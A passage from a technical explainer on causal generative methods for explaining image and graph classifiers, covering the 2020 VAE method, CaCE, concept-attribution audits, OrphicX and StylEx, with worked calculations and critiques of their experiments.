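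Changing $\alpha$ turns 3s into 8s and 8s into 3s and changes the border colour, while the digit keeps its slant and stroke thickness. Changing any of the seven $\beta$ factors alters the digit's style, such as its slant or stroke thickness, without changing the border colour. Verhoeven and colleagues had to rewrite the code because the published version did not run at first, but they found the same pattern.

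This description of the sweeps is based on visual inspection, which could easily miss a slight thickening. The paper gives no measurements of thickness or slant along the $\alpha$ sweep, though both are easy to compute for a digit.

A bigger limitation is that the classifier is almost perfect. An accuracy of 99.6% means about eight mistakes on roughly 2,000 test digits, so the classifier's labels are nearly the same as the true labels. A method that separated the digits by their true labels, without using the classifier, would probably have produced much the same $\alpha$ sweep. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method explains the classifier or the handwriting. A harder test would give the classifier a known flaw, say by adding a grey dot to the corner of half the training images and labelling those images "8" whatever digit they contain. Researchers could then check whether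 $\alpha$ controlled the dot.

### Ones, fours and nines

The second digit classifier distinguishes 1s, 4s and 9s, also with 99.6% accuracy. Its explanation uses two causal factors, two noncausal factors and $\lambda=0.1$. The noncausal factors again change rotation and thickness without changing the label.

Ordinary sweeps jump from one digit to the next, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also drew some in much finer steps around the points where the label changes. In one of these, raising $\alpha_1$ extends the left branch of a 4 until it closes into the loop of a 9, while the stem stays in place. This is probably the most useful picture in the paper because it shows a single feature, the gap at the top of an open 4, and roughly how far that gap has to close before the label changes.

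In the version by Verhoeven and colleagues, the sweep continues and the 9 gradually turns into a 1. Changing a single causal factor can therefore take the image through all three labels, so the distinctions between labels are not neatly divided between $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The objective does not require such a division, since it leaves two causal factors free to rotate.

### Four saliency methods on the same digits

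To compare their sweeps with existing explanations, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues took the first 3 and the first 8 in the validation set and applied four popular methods to the same classifier:

- LIME cuts the digit into patches, switches them on and off in 10,000 altered copies, and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. The map shows the ten patches with the most weight.
- DeepSHAP divides the difference between this digit's output and the average output among the pixels, using 1,000 random training digits as the reference.
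- Integrated Gradients adds up the classifier's gradients along a path of 50 steps from an entirely black image to the digit.
- L2X, the patch-selecting method from 2018, picks four patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

Each method produces a map over the digit. The paper shows two sweeps beside these maps. Sweeping $\alpha$ turns one digit into the other, and sweeping one noncausal factor rotates the digit. The paper concludes that only the sweeps separate the digit's loops from its style.

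Part of the contrast comes from how two of the maps work. Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the score

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial P\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $x$ is the digit, $x'$ the black starting image and $P$ the probability of the label. The gap on the left of a 3 is black in both images, so $x_i-x'_i=0$ and the score there is exactly zero, however heavily the classifier relies on the gap. L2X has a similar blind spot. It multiplies every patch outside its selection by zero, which does nothing to a patch that is already black. DeepSHAP can give credit to the gap, because many of its 1,000 reference digits have ink there. A different baseline for Integrated Gradients would have made that comparison fairer, though the resulting map would still not separate loop from thickness.

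The comparison includes no quantitative results, and two conference reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues objected to it. One wrote that it was "not really a comparison" because the other methods give explanations in a different format, and repeated the complaint after reading the authors' response. The other found it strange to place maps beside generated images.

The formats are not as far apart as that suggests. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in $\alpha$ on the classifier's output is

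$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=\sum_i\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial\alpha}$$

The first factor in each term is the gradient that a basic saliency map displays, provided that the map keeps the gradient's sign. The second is the change in that pixel as $\alpha$ rises, which only the decoder provides. One could therefore use each kind of explanation to predict how the output will change when someone thickens a stroke or closes a loop, and score the predictions. The sweep should give better predictions because the map lacks the second factor, but it would be useful to know how much better.

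The first of these two reviewers also asked for a comparison with other generative models that learn disentangled factors. Suppose a plain VAE, trained without the causal influence term, already had one factor that turned 3s into 8s. A user could find it by measuring the information flow from each factor after training, and would save most of the computation. The paper has no such comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues trained plain VAEs with the same networks, but they report only the training time. Without this comparison, the images show that the method works but not how much the causal influence term contributes.

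The reviewer who found the pairing strange also said that sweeps work well in simple cases but are less likely to help someone who doesn't already know which differences matter. A third reviewer similarly complained that $\alpha$ has no name and is too coarse for a user to explain a decision with. Readers of the paper know how a 3 differs from an 8 and recognise the difference at once in the $\alpha$ sweep, but a pathologist looking at a sweep between two rare kinds of cell might see a dozen small changes and not know which to name.

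### T-shirts, dresses and coats

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains pictures of garments. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on three of its classes (T-shirts, dresses and coats), which look more alike than digits do. The classifier's accuracy was 95.2%. The explanation uses two causal factors, four noncausal factors and $\lambda=0.05$.

Here they ran two quantitative tests. The first computes the information flow from each factor to the classifier's output separately, with all the other factors drawn from the prior. The second starts from real images and removes one aspect at a time:

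1. Encode a validation image to get its six factors.
2. Replace one of them with a random draw from the prior.
3. Decode the result and run the classifier on it.
4. Check whether the classifier still gives the garment's true label.

They also report accuracy on the original images and on images that the VAE encoded and decoded without replacing any factor. The second accuracy matters because the VAE loses fine detail even when it reconstructs the garment's shape perfectly, and this loss is unrelated to the replaced factor.

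As hoped, the information flow is large from the two causal factors and small from the four noncausal factors. In the second test, replacing a causal factor lowers accuracy significantly, while replacing a noncausal one makes a negligible difference. The paper shows these results in bar charts without printing the values, but they can be recovered with a script that recomputes both charts from the trained networks. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the script in *Code for "Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers"*. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same pattern for clothing and extended both tests to the two digit classifiers, with similar results.

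The first test is weak evidence by itself. Training rewards information flow from $\alpha$, so a large flow mostly confirms that the training worked. The accuracy test is more independent because it uses real garments and their true labels. It also avoids the black squares that make pixel deletion hard to interpret, although a random draw can still create unrealistic combinations, for example a coat's outline with a neckline that no coat in the data has.

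### Why the two tests can rank factors differently

One reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper found it odd that the charts show higher information flow from $\alpha_2$ than from $\alpha_1$, even though replacing $\alpha_1$ reduces accuracy more.

A natural guess is that the tests measure different kinds of influence. The flow from one factor averages over all the others, so it is single influence, whereas the accuracy test keeps an image's other factors fixed, which is closer to conditional influence. With two causal factors, however, this guess fails. The joint information can be split in two orders:

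$$I(\alpha_1;Y)+I(\alpha_2;Y\,|\,\alpha_1)=I(\alpha_2;Y)+I(\alpha_1;Y\,|\,\alpha_2)$$

If $\alpha_2$ has the larger single influence, it must also have the larger conditional influence, by the same margin. Also holding $\beta$ fixed can change that margin, but by less than 0.07 nats in this experiment, because $\beta$ has so little influence left.

A better explanation is that information flow measures uncertainty, while accuracy counts wrong labels. The table below shows an invented classifier in which $\alpha_1$ has two equally likely settings and $\alpha_2$ has eight. T, D and C stand for T-shirt, dress and coat.

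| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ low | T | T | T | T | T | T | D | C |
| $\alpha_1$ high | D | D | D | D | D | C | T | D |

Redrawing $\alpha_1$ at random changes the label more often than redrawing $\alpha_2$. If we redraw $\alpha_1$, half the draws repeat the old setting and the other half move to the other row, where the label is always different, so the label stays the same 50% of the time. If we redraw $\alpha_2$, we stay in the same row, where six cells share one label and the other two labels have one cell each. The new label then matches the old one with probability $(6^2+1^2+1^2)/8^2$, or 59%.

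But the information flow is 0.25 nats from $\alpha_1$ and 0.29 from $\alpha_2$. Knowing only $\alpha_1$ leaves three possible labels, two of them rare, while knowing only $\alpha_2$ leaves two equally likely ones. Rare labels add more to entropy than to the number of errors, so the two tests rank the factors differently.

The tests also use different samples, since the flow test draws every factor from the prior, whereas the accuracy test starts from the codes of real garments, which may be distributed differently. Accuracy is also measured against the true labels, so a replacement can occasionally correct one of the classifier's mistakes. Chance is a less likely explanation unless the gap is small, because with about 1,800 validation images of these three classes, each accuracy figure should be right to within two or three percentage points.

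The ranking deserves little weight in any case, because the two causal factors can rotate and another training run could give different bars.

### How much of the classifier the causal factors account for

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call a high $\mathcal C$ a certificate that the generative model has enough capacity. This clothing explanation was the earlier example, with 1.03 nats out of a possible 1.10. In bits, that is 1.486 out of 1.585, so $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$ is at most 0.099, and the best guess of the label from $\alpha$ is wrong at most about 5% of the time.

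The step from entropy to error relies on the fact that an error rate of $\varepsilon$ requires at least $2\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty. To see why, take one value of $\alpha$ and suppose the best guess at the label is wrong with probability $e$. For $e$ up to one half, the entropy is lowest when a single other label accounts for all the errors, and it then equals

$$h(e)=-e\log_2e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

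This curve bulges upwards from 0 at $e=0$ to 1 at $e=\tfrac12$, so it lies above the straight line $2e$ between those points. The entropy is also above that line at the higher error rates possible with three labels. Averaging over all values of $\alpha$ gives $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)\ge2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the overall error rate.

The bound is reached if, given $\alpha$, the label is certain for 90% of the images and two labels are equally likely for the other 10%. If the same uncertainty were spread evenly over all values of $\alpha$, the guess would be wrong only about 1.3% of the time.

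These results are for images generated by the decoder, which may well be easier to classify than real ones. On real test images, the classifier is wrong 4.8% of the time. If its probabilities were well calibrated, so that labels given a probability of 70% were right 70% of the time, then by the same inequality its uncertainty would be at least 0.096 bits per real image. On generated images, the classifier's uncertainty, the influence of $\beta$ and anything else that $\alpha$ leaves out must all fit within 0.099 bits, which leaves little room. Either the classifier is overconfident, as neural networks often are, or the decoder mostly generates garments that are easy to label.

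The 5% bound applies to real images only to the extent that the generator matches them. If the combinations of $\alpha$ and label occur with different frequencies in real data, the error can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. A distance of 0.1 would raise the bound to 15%. Encoding real garments, predicting the classifier's label from $\alpha$ alone and counting the mistakes would measure the error directly, but the paper does not report this result. The closest figure is accuracy on the re-encoded images, which also depend on $\beta$.

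### How much influence is left for the noncausal factors

With $\alpha$ held fixed, the influence of $\beta$ cannot exceed $H(Y\,|\,\alpha)$, so the same limit of 0.099 bits, or about 0.07 nats, applies to it. This limit covers all four noncausal factors together, as well as the flow from each one, which the bar chart shows. This partly answers the reviewer who saw no guarantee outside the Gaussian case, because a user can compute this guarantee for any classifier, though only after training.

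A small average influence can still hide a large effect on a few images. Suppose $\alpha$ determines the label for 90% of garments, while for the other 10% $\beta$ alone decides between "dress" and "coat", with each equally likely. The influence of $\beta$ is then $0.1\times\ln2\approx0.07$ nats, which is at the ceiling. Redrawing $\beta$ would change the label of only 5% of all garments, which would barely show in a chart of average accuracy. But for the 10% of garments that depend on $\beta$, an explanation based only on $\alpha$ would omit the entire reason for the label.

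### How large the generative model has to be

One reviewer of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked what happens when the explaining model is much smaller or larger than the classifier. The paper includes an experiment on the smaller case. It varies the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each convolutional layer of the VAE, between 8 and 64, and repeats the training with different values of $\lambda$ while keeping the clothing classifier the same.

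| Filters per layer | Parameters in the whole VAE (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 12,000 |
| 16 | 32,000 |
| 32 | 97,000 |
| 48 | 194,000 |
| 64 | 324,000 |

With few filters, no value of $\lambda$ gave satisfactory results for both causal influence and data fidelity. At $\lambda\approx0.013$ with 8 filters, sweeping $\alpha_1$ still changes the label and sweeping $\beta_1$ still does not, but the generated garments look little like the training images. With 64 filters at the same $\lambda$, the factors separate and the garments look realistic.

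The 8-filter model shows in practice why an explainer needs a good $\mathcal D$ as well as a good $\mathcal C$. It separates the factors roughly as intended, so a user who looked only at $\mathcal C$ could mistake it for an adequate explainer.

The clothing experiment also suggests that a generative model can be considerably smaller than the classifier it explains, at least in this case. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, the classifier has about 1.2 million parameters, nearly all of them in one fully connected layer. The 64-filter VAE has 324,000. The VAE needs to match the variety of the images, and small grey pictures of three kinds of garment do not vary very much.

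### Larger images and more labels

Every image in these experiments is greyscale and 28 pixels wide, and no classifier has more than three labels. The meta-reviewer asked O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to discuss how the method would work with complex classifiers. The final paper includes advice on choosing the generative model's capacity but no test on larger images.

Some of the difficulties follow from the method's formulas. A colour photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit, and each training step would still require thousands of generated images. The number of draws of $\alpha$ would also have to increase, because with 100 draws the estimate of $\mathcal C$ cannot exceed $\ln100\approx4.6$ nats, while the true value for a classifier with 1,000 labels could be as high as 6.9 nats. This limit arises because each group of images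 makes up a hundredth of the average that the estimate compares it with, so the ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed 100.

The certificate also weakens as the number of labels grows. In the clothing experiment, $\mathcal C$ reached 94% of its maximum, which limited the error to 5%. With 1,000 labels, 94% of the maximum would leave about 0.62 bits of uncertainty, so the best guess could be wrong 31% of the time.

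Verhoeven and colleagues tried the method in a harder domain, choosing text over larger images. Their classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 84% accuracy. A text VAE with 32 factors took more than five hours to train, compared with under three minutes for the classifier. Estimating $\mathcal C$ throughout that training would have been too slow, so they added the causal influence term in a later fine-tuning stage. No version improved on that term for more than three epochs, and none separated causal from noncausal factors. They suspect that known problems with generating text may have caused the failure, so it is little evidence of how the method would perform on photographs.

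Their study is the only replication found in a limited search up to 2026, and its image experiments use the same datasets as the original. The search found no benchmark of the method on larger images, though one may exist.

Another practical obstacle is the need for training data, which one reviewer pointed out are often confidential. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues answer in the paper that any dataset will do, and that the explanation will then describe which aspects of that dataset matter to the classifier. A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere might even find an explanation based on its own scans more useful, but it would still need enough scans to train a generative model.

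A user with several classifiers also has to train a new generative model for each one, because the training objective includes the classifier's output. *Causal Generative Explainers using Counterfactual Inference* (2024) instead builds its explanations on any pretrained causal generative model, so it needs no special training for each classifier. However, its factors don't adapt to the classifier, and its case study again uses handwritten digits.

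## Factors with common causes: labelled concepts and graph classifiers

The 2020 method draws its latent factors independently, so setting a factor gives the same result as observing it. In real photographs, the properties that people can name are rarely independent, because a common cause often influences several of them. Setting one of these properties can therefore give a different result from observing it.

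Suppose that half the photographs in a collection come from farms and half from beaches. A cow appears in 90% of the farm photographs and 10% of the beach ones. The classifier responds only to the background, and gives the label "cow" a probability of 95% for farm photographs and 5% for beach ones. Among photographs with a cow, the average output is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Among photographs without one, it is 14%. This difference of 72 percentage points comes from the background, and the cow itself has no effect on the output. If an editor pasted a cow into every photograph, the average would be 50%, and it would also be 50% if the editor removed every cow.

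The photographer's location is a confounder, a common cause that links the cow to the label through the background. If the data include a variable $W$ that blocks every such link, we can compute the effect of an intervention without editing any photographs, as we did for the sprinkler with the season as $W$. This calculation is called backdoor adjustment. With the background as $W$, we compare grass photographs with and without a cow, do the same for sand photographs, and average the two differences. Both differences are zero, so the adjusted effect is zero.

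Adjustment requires someone to identify and record the confounders, and the data must include every combination of concept and confounder. If no photograph showed a cow on sand, for example, there would be no way to compare sand scenes with and without a cow. The alternative is to generate the missing photographs.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, took this second route. Their concepts are properties that annotators have marked as present or absent, such as "car" or "blonde hair". The effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

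$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb E[f(I)\,|\,do(C=1)]-\mathbb E[f(I)\,|\,do(C=0)]$$

where $I$ is the image and $f(I)$ the probability of one label. This is the average causal effect under another name, and it has the same blind spots. Replacing the interventions with ordinary conditioning gives a non-causal baseline that the paper calls ConExp. For the cow, ConExp is 0.72 and CaCE is 0.

As in the 2020 causal graph, arrows run from the concepts to the image and from the image to the output, but here the concepts can have common causes. The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. This assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other.

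Goyal and colleagues did not trust backdoor adjustment for photographs, because nobody can list everything that influences both a concept and the rest of the image. They used a conditional VAE instead, whose encoder and decoder receive the class label and the concept label as extra inputs. It gives two estimates:

- Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a random code, decodes it with the concept switched on and then off, and averages the difference in the classifier's output over many codes. The class label stays the same within each pair.
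- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real image. It encodes the image, decodes it with the concept label flipped, and compares the classifier's output on the real image with its output on the generated one.

The second estimate can be computed for a single image, which the first cannot.

### Tests with a known answer

To check the estimates, Goyal and colleagues built datasets in which they could change the concept exactly. In one, each image shows a bar whose orientation is the class and whose colour is the concept. In another, they pasted the same cut-out object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, two scenes that a classifier easily confuses. They varied how often the concept appeared in each class, trained a classifier for each variation, and measured the true effect by switching the concept in the test images.

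| Images | Concept present in each class | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
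| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Over the eight settings, the average error is 0.03 for Dec-CaCE and 0.25 for ConExp. In the first row, the classifier ignores colour, but 60% of horizontal bars and 40% of vertical ones are red. If the classes are equally large, any classifier that gets the orientation right will score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on ConExp, because colour and orientation are correlated in the dataset.

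EncDec-CaCE has an average error of 0.20, and on the scenes it does worse than ConExp. It usually underestimates the effect, perhaps because the code of a real image still contains traces of the concept, so flipping the label only partly changes the picture. These errors weaken the case for using it on single images, although it did well on a third dataset of coloured digits, where both VAE estimates were within 0.005 of the true effect and ConExp was 1.6 to 2.1 times too large.

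The comparison also included TCAV, a 2018 method by Been Kim and colleagues. TCAV finds a direction in the classifier's internal activations that separates images with a concept from images without it, then reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction raises a label's score. In the first row of the table, it gave colour a score of 0.76, which is misleadingly high because the classifier ignores colour. The size of the gap between this score and the CaCE value means little, since TCAV scores are shares of images and CaCE is a change in probability. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a likely mechanism for the misleading score. When two concepts are correlated in the labelled images, their learned directions overlap, so a step towards one is partly a step towards the other.

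The same weakness appears in work on text classifiers. *CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of texts that differ in one concept, so researchers can compare the concept's predicted effect with the actual change in the classifier's output. Most of the explanation methods it tested, including ConExp and TCAV, did not beat a simple baseline.

The VAE succeeds in these image tests, but in all of them the concept is correlated with the class label, which the VAE receives as an input. Holding the label fixed while changing the concept amounts to backdoor adjustment for the label, so the tests cover only the confounder that the model can control. They do not cover concepts that vary with something unlabelled.

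Real photographs would contain such cases, but they provide no exact effect to compare estimates with. For a classifier of celebrity faces by gender, Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a generative model that edits attributes of a face, to get a stand-in for the true effect of blonde hair. In the most biased dataset, StarGAN gave an effect of 0.523, EncDec-CaCE 0.513 and ConExp 0.752. The first two are close, but they would also be close if both generators had learned to add make-up along with blonde hair.

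The paper proposes two checks for this situation. One uses the class label itself as the concept, which should have a large effect, and the other uses a random tag, which should have none. On the coloured digits, where the largest possible value is 0.2, the estimated effect was 0.152 for the label and 0.003 for the tag. Failing either check would suggest a problem with the estimate, but the paper acknowledges that passing both does not establish that it is right.

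*A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) shows why no such check could be conclusive. With an unobserved confounder, the same images can support different predictions about what an intervention would produce. For coloured digits and celebrity faces, varying one training weight produced VAEs that fitted the observed images almost equally well but generated different images under intervention. A single CaCE value from a single VAE therefore understates the uncertainty, and how to find the full range of effects that a dataset allows remains an open question.

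### What labels buy and what they cost

A labelled concept has a name, so a user can read "blonde hair raises the probability of 'woman' by 0.5" without interpreting a factor sweep. Labels also remove the rotation problem, because annotators have decided which images have blonde hair, and a decoder that mixed that concept with another would not match their labels. People can also sometimes change a named concept by hand, which made the tests with bars and pasted objects possible.

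The method's main limitation is that it can test only what someone thought to label. If a classifier relied on a grey dot in the corner of its training images, a list of facial attributes would not include the dot. Sweeping a learned factor might reveal it, though a user would still have to notice it. Annotation also takes work, and yes-or-no labels are crude. In the celebrity dataset, "young" is either true or false, so a generator trained on those labels tends to produce images of people at one of two ages.

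*OCCAM* (2026) does not use a fixed list of concepts. It proposes concepts separately for each photograph, removes them one at a time, and measures the change in the classifier's scores. It uses no other information from the classifier. Removing an object leaves the rest of the scene in place, so a correlation between cows and grass across the dataset does not directly affect the comparison. Such a correlation can still affect it through whatever fills the gap, as with the snow behind the wolves.

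Labelling concepts also doesn't determine which of them should change together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) defines an explicit causal model over the labelled concepts and uses StarGAN to generate the resulting faces. It measures the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that setting a concept to a new value would change the classifier's decision, among people who currently have the old value and the old decision.

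One classifier labels faces as attractive or not. In the causal model, make-up affects whether a nose looks pointy and whether eyebrows look arched. Among young women without make-up whom the classifier labelled unattractive, adding make-up would change the decision with probability 0.410 if the nose and eyebrows can change as a result. Every causal model that fits both the graph and the data gives a probability between 0.401 and 0.442. Treating the concepts as independent, so that only the make-up changes, gives 0.353.

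The two figures are better described as measuring different effects than, as Bjøru and colleagues conclude, as showing that the independent version underestimates the true effect. A developer who wants to know whether the classifier responds to make-up itself needs the effect of make-up alone, while someone asking what would happen if a person put on make-up needs the effect that includes its consequences. The cow example is different because the background was not a consequence of the cow and should be held fixed in both cases.

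The second question requires a causal graph, which is hard to get right. Bjøru and colleagues learned theirs from the data and used a language model to choose the direction of most arrows. Their graph includes an arrow from gender to smiling, which they admit arguably does not represent a real causal process. They also forced age and gender to be independent, even though the two are dependent in the data.

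Their results also disagree sharply with TCAV. For women whom the classifier labelled unattractive, TCAV gives arched eyebrows a score of 0.995, the highest of any concept. By their measure, the probability of sufficiency, adding arched eyebrows changes the decision for only 3.4% of the young women in this group, and removing arched eyebrows changes it for 8.5% of those who have them. Part of the gap arises because TCAV counts any increase in the classifier's score, however small, while the probability of sufficiency counts only changes of decision. Correlated concepts may explain the rest, but the experiment cannot show which method is more accurate because the correct answer is unknown.

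### Auditing many correlated concepts at once

The clearest recent test of correlated concepts against a known answer concerns a method that needs no generative model. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, start from a few hundred labelled images and record the activations of one layer of the classifier. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, subtract them, and repeat on what is left.
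2. Within each combination, go through the concepts from the largest weight to the smallest and credit each with the variance that earlier ones have not already explained.
3. Report whatever variance remains as unexplained.

The rule divides credit among the concepts and the true outcome, such as the diagnosis. When two concepts overlap, the one with the larger weight gets all the credit for what they share. In the photographs of cows, grass would get all the credit. Dividing credit between correlated causes is an old problem, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a convention, chosen to avoid false alarms. If a classifier used both overlapping concepts, the one with the smaller weight would get too little credit.

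The method was tested on a simulator that draws small images from a known causal graph, which made it possible to intervene on each concept and measure how much a layer changed. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the classifier, and many of these were correlated with a concept that did. For 90 trained classifiers, each method's division of credit among the concepts was compared with the true division, using a distance from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the layer before the output, the method's median distance was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives.

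The advantage disappears at the output, where the new method scored 0.15 and the best alternative, partial $R^2$, scored 0.14. Partial $R^2$ is the share of variance that a concept explains after a regression has accounted for all the other concepts. Users of a black-box classifier can observe only the output layer, so they may do as well with ordinary regression if the concepts have labels.

Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images that never contained a simulated microscope lens, so it could not have learned to use the lens. They then audited it on images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Throughout, their new method attributed less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers to the lens. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from the activations, attributed up to 12% to it.

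In a second application, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, and the method attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When the team retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Having fewer training scans may explain some of this drop, but the result is consistent with the original network relying mainly on sex.

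The method remains observational. The paper recommends follow-up tests for any concept the method flags, and does not settle when its shares can be read as causal. The method also misses concepts that the activations encode nonlinearly, although these show up in the unexplained remainder.

### Graph classifiers and their node attributes

Latent factors can also be confounded without labelled concepts, for example in explanations of graph classifiers. These classifiers take a network of nodes connected by edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds, and output a probability for each label. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) adapted the 2020 method to explain them.

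The input has two parts. $A$ records which nodes are connected, and $W$ holds the attributes of the nodes, such as the type of each atom. As in the 2020 method, the latent factors divide into causal ones, $\alpha$, and the rest, $\beta$, which the paper calls spurious. A decoder turns both into the edges $A$. The attributes do not pass through the decoder and go straight to the classifier:

$$\{\alpha,\beta\}\to A\to Y\leftarrow W,\qquad W\to\{\alpha,\beta\}$$

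The last arrow makes $W$ a confounder. Carbon and nitrogen form different bonds, so the atoms in a molecule influence the factors that describe its edges. The atoms also affect the label directly. If a classifier responded only to the presence of nitrogen, the factors for the bonds would still predict its output, even though rearranging the bonds would not change that output.

Lin and colleagues deal with this by backdoor adjustment, with the attributes as $W$:

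$$p(y\,|\,do(\alpha))=\sum_W p(W)\,p(y\,|\,\alpha,W)$$

Their Theorem 2.1 computes the information flow from these adjusted probabilities. (The printed theorem omits the weight $p(\alpha)$ when it averages them over the settings of $\alpha$, but the derivation in the appendix includes it.) The flow no longer equals the mutual information $I(\alpha;Y)$, because ordinary conditioning would weight the attributes by $p(W\,|\,\alpha)$.

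To estimate the flow, the method draws 25 values of $\alpha$ and combines each with 5 sets of attributes from the dataset. For each pair it draws 100 values of $\beta$ and generates 2 graphs from each. That makes 25,000 graphs per estimate, ten times the number of images in most of the 2020 experiments. The attributes and the latent factors need not come from the same molecule, which breaks the correlation between them but can produce molecules that could not exist.

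Adjustment is possible here because the confounder is a separate part of the input, so nobody has to label it. A photograph has no such part, so adjusting learned image factors in the same way would require labels for at least the confounders. For example, a hospital would need a record of which scanner produced each image.

The training objective combines the information flow with the usual VAE loss and two other terms. One favours explanations with few edges, and the other favours explanations that the classifier gives nearly the same output as the full graph. The final explanation is a subset of the edges in one graph, so it is local, whereas the 2020 method gave global factors. Both methods need the classifier's gradients during training.

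Lin and colleagues measured how often the classifier gives the selected subgraph the same label as the whole graph. On a synthetic network with small house-shaped patterns attached, explanations of five edges kept the label 82.4% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the best of three earlier methods. With six edges the figures were 97.1% and 94.1%, a difference of only one or two nodes in a test set of 50. For molecules that may cause mutations, explanations with 70% of the bonds kept the label 77.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the next-best method, though a chemist might reasonably object that an explanation containing 70% of a molecule is too long.

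In one experiment, they trained the same model without the causal influence term, a comparison the 2020 paper lacked, and measured the flow from each of its 16 latent factors. The influence was spread over all 16, whereas with the term it was concentrated in the three causal factors. This is good evidence that, at least for graphs, the term concentrates influence in a way that a plain VAE does not.

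The evidence for the adjustment is much weaker. To test it, Lin and colleagues divided the molecules into two clusters by their attributes, trained the explainer on one and evaluated it on the other. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 67.1% with 70% of the bonds, and from 83.2% to 81.5% with 90%. On a second set of molecules, it fell from 77.1% to 71.6% with 70% of the bonds and rose from 85.4% to 87.3% with 90%. Lin and colleagues call the method robust to the shift, which is generous given the ten-point drop. They did not run the same test on the earlier methods or on a version of OrphicX with ordinary conditioning in place of the adjustment, so the results cannot show whether correcting for the attributes improved the explanations.

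## StylEx, and whether people can tell what a factor shows

StylEx, a system from Google, learns its factors without concept labels, as the 2020 method does, but from colour photographs of faces, animals, leaves and eyes. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) call the 2020 method the closest in spirit to their own, but point out that it handles only small images and shows no explanation that combines several changes.

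### Bringing the classifier into the training

StylEx replaces the VAE with a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator, a version of StyleGAN2, produces an image layer by layer. A code vector $w$ sets a list of numbers for each layer, and each number scales one of the patterns in that layer. These thousands of numbers are called style coordinates. Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that a single coordinate often controls one recognisable property of the image.

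An ordinary StyleGAN2 has no information about the classifier, so it may leave out details that the classifier relies on. StylEx brings the classifier in at two points:

1. An encoder turns a real image $x$ into a code $w$.
2. The system appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to $w$ and computes the style coordinates from both.
3. The generator draws an image $x'$ from the coordinates.
4. Training penalises $x'$ for looking unrealistic, for differing from $x$, and for receiving a different output from the classifier.

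The last penalty is a KL divergence between the classifier's two outputs:

$$\mathcal L_{cls}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

To reduce the penalty, the generator has to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to, even a spot of a few pixels on a retina. The 2020 objective rewards a few chosen factors for changing the classifier's output. The StylEx objective does not reward any coordinate for this, so the influential ones have to be found afterwards. Training still requires the classifier's gradients, because the penalty depends on how the classifier responds to $x'$.

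### Searching the coordinates

The search procedure, AttFind, looks for coordinates that raise the score of a chosen class $y$, such as "cat". It starts with $N$ images that the classifier puts in another class. For every image $x$, it moves each coordinate $s$ a fixed step up and then down, and averages the change in the raw score:

$$\bar\Delta_{s,d}=\frac1N\sum_x\big[C_y(\tilde x_{s,d})-C_y(x)\big]$$

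Here $d$ is the direction of the step and $\tilde x_{s,d}$ is the altered image. AttFind keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average, sets aside the images whose score rose by more than a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

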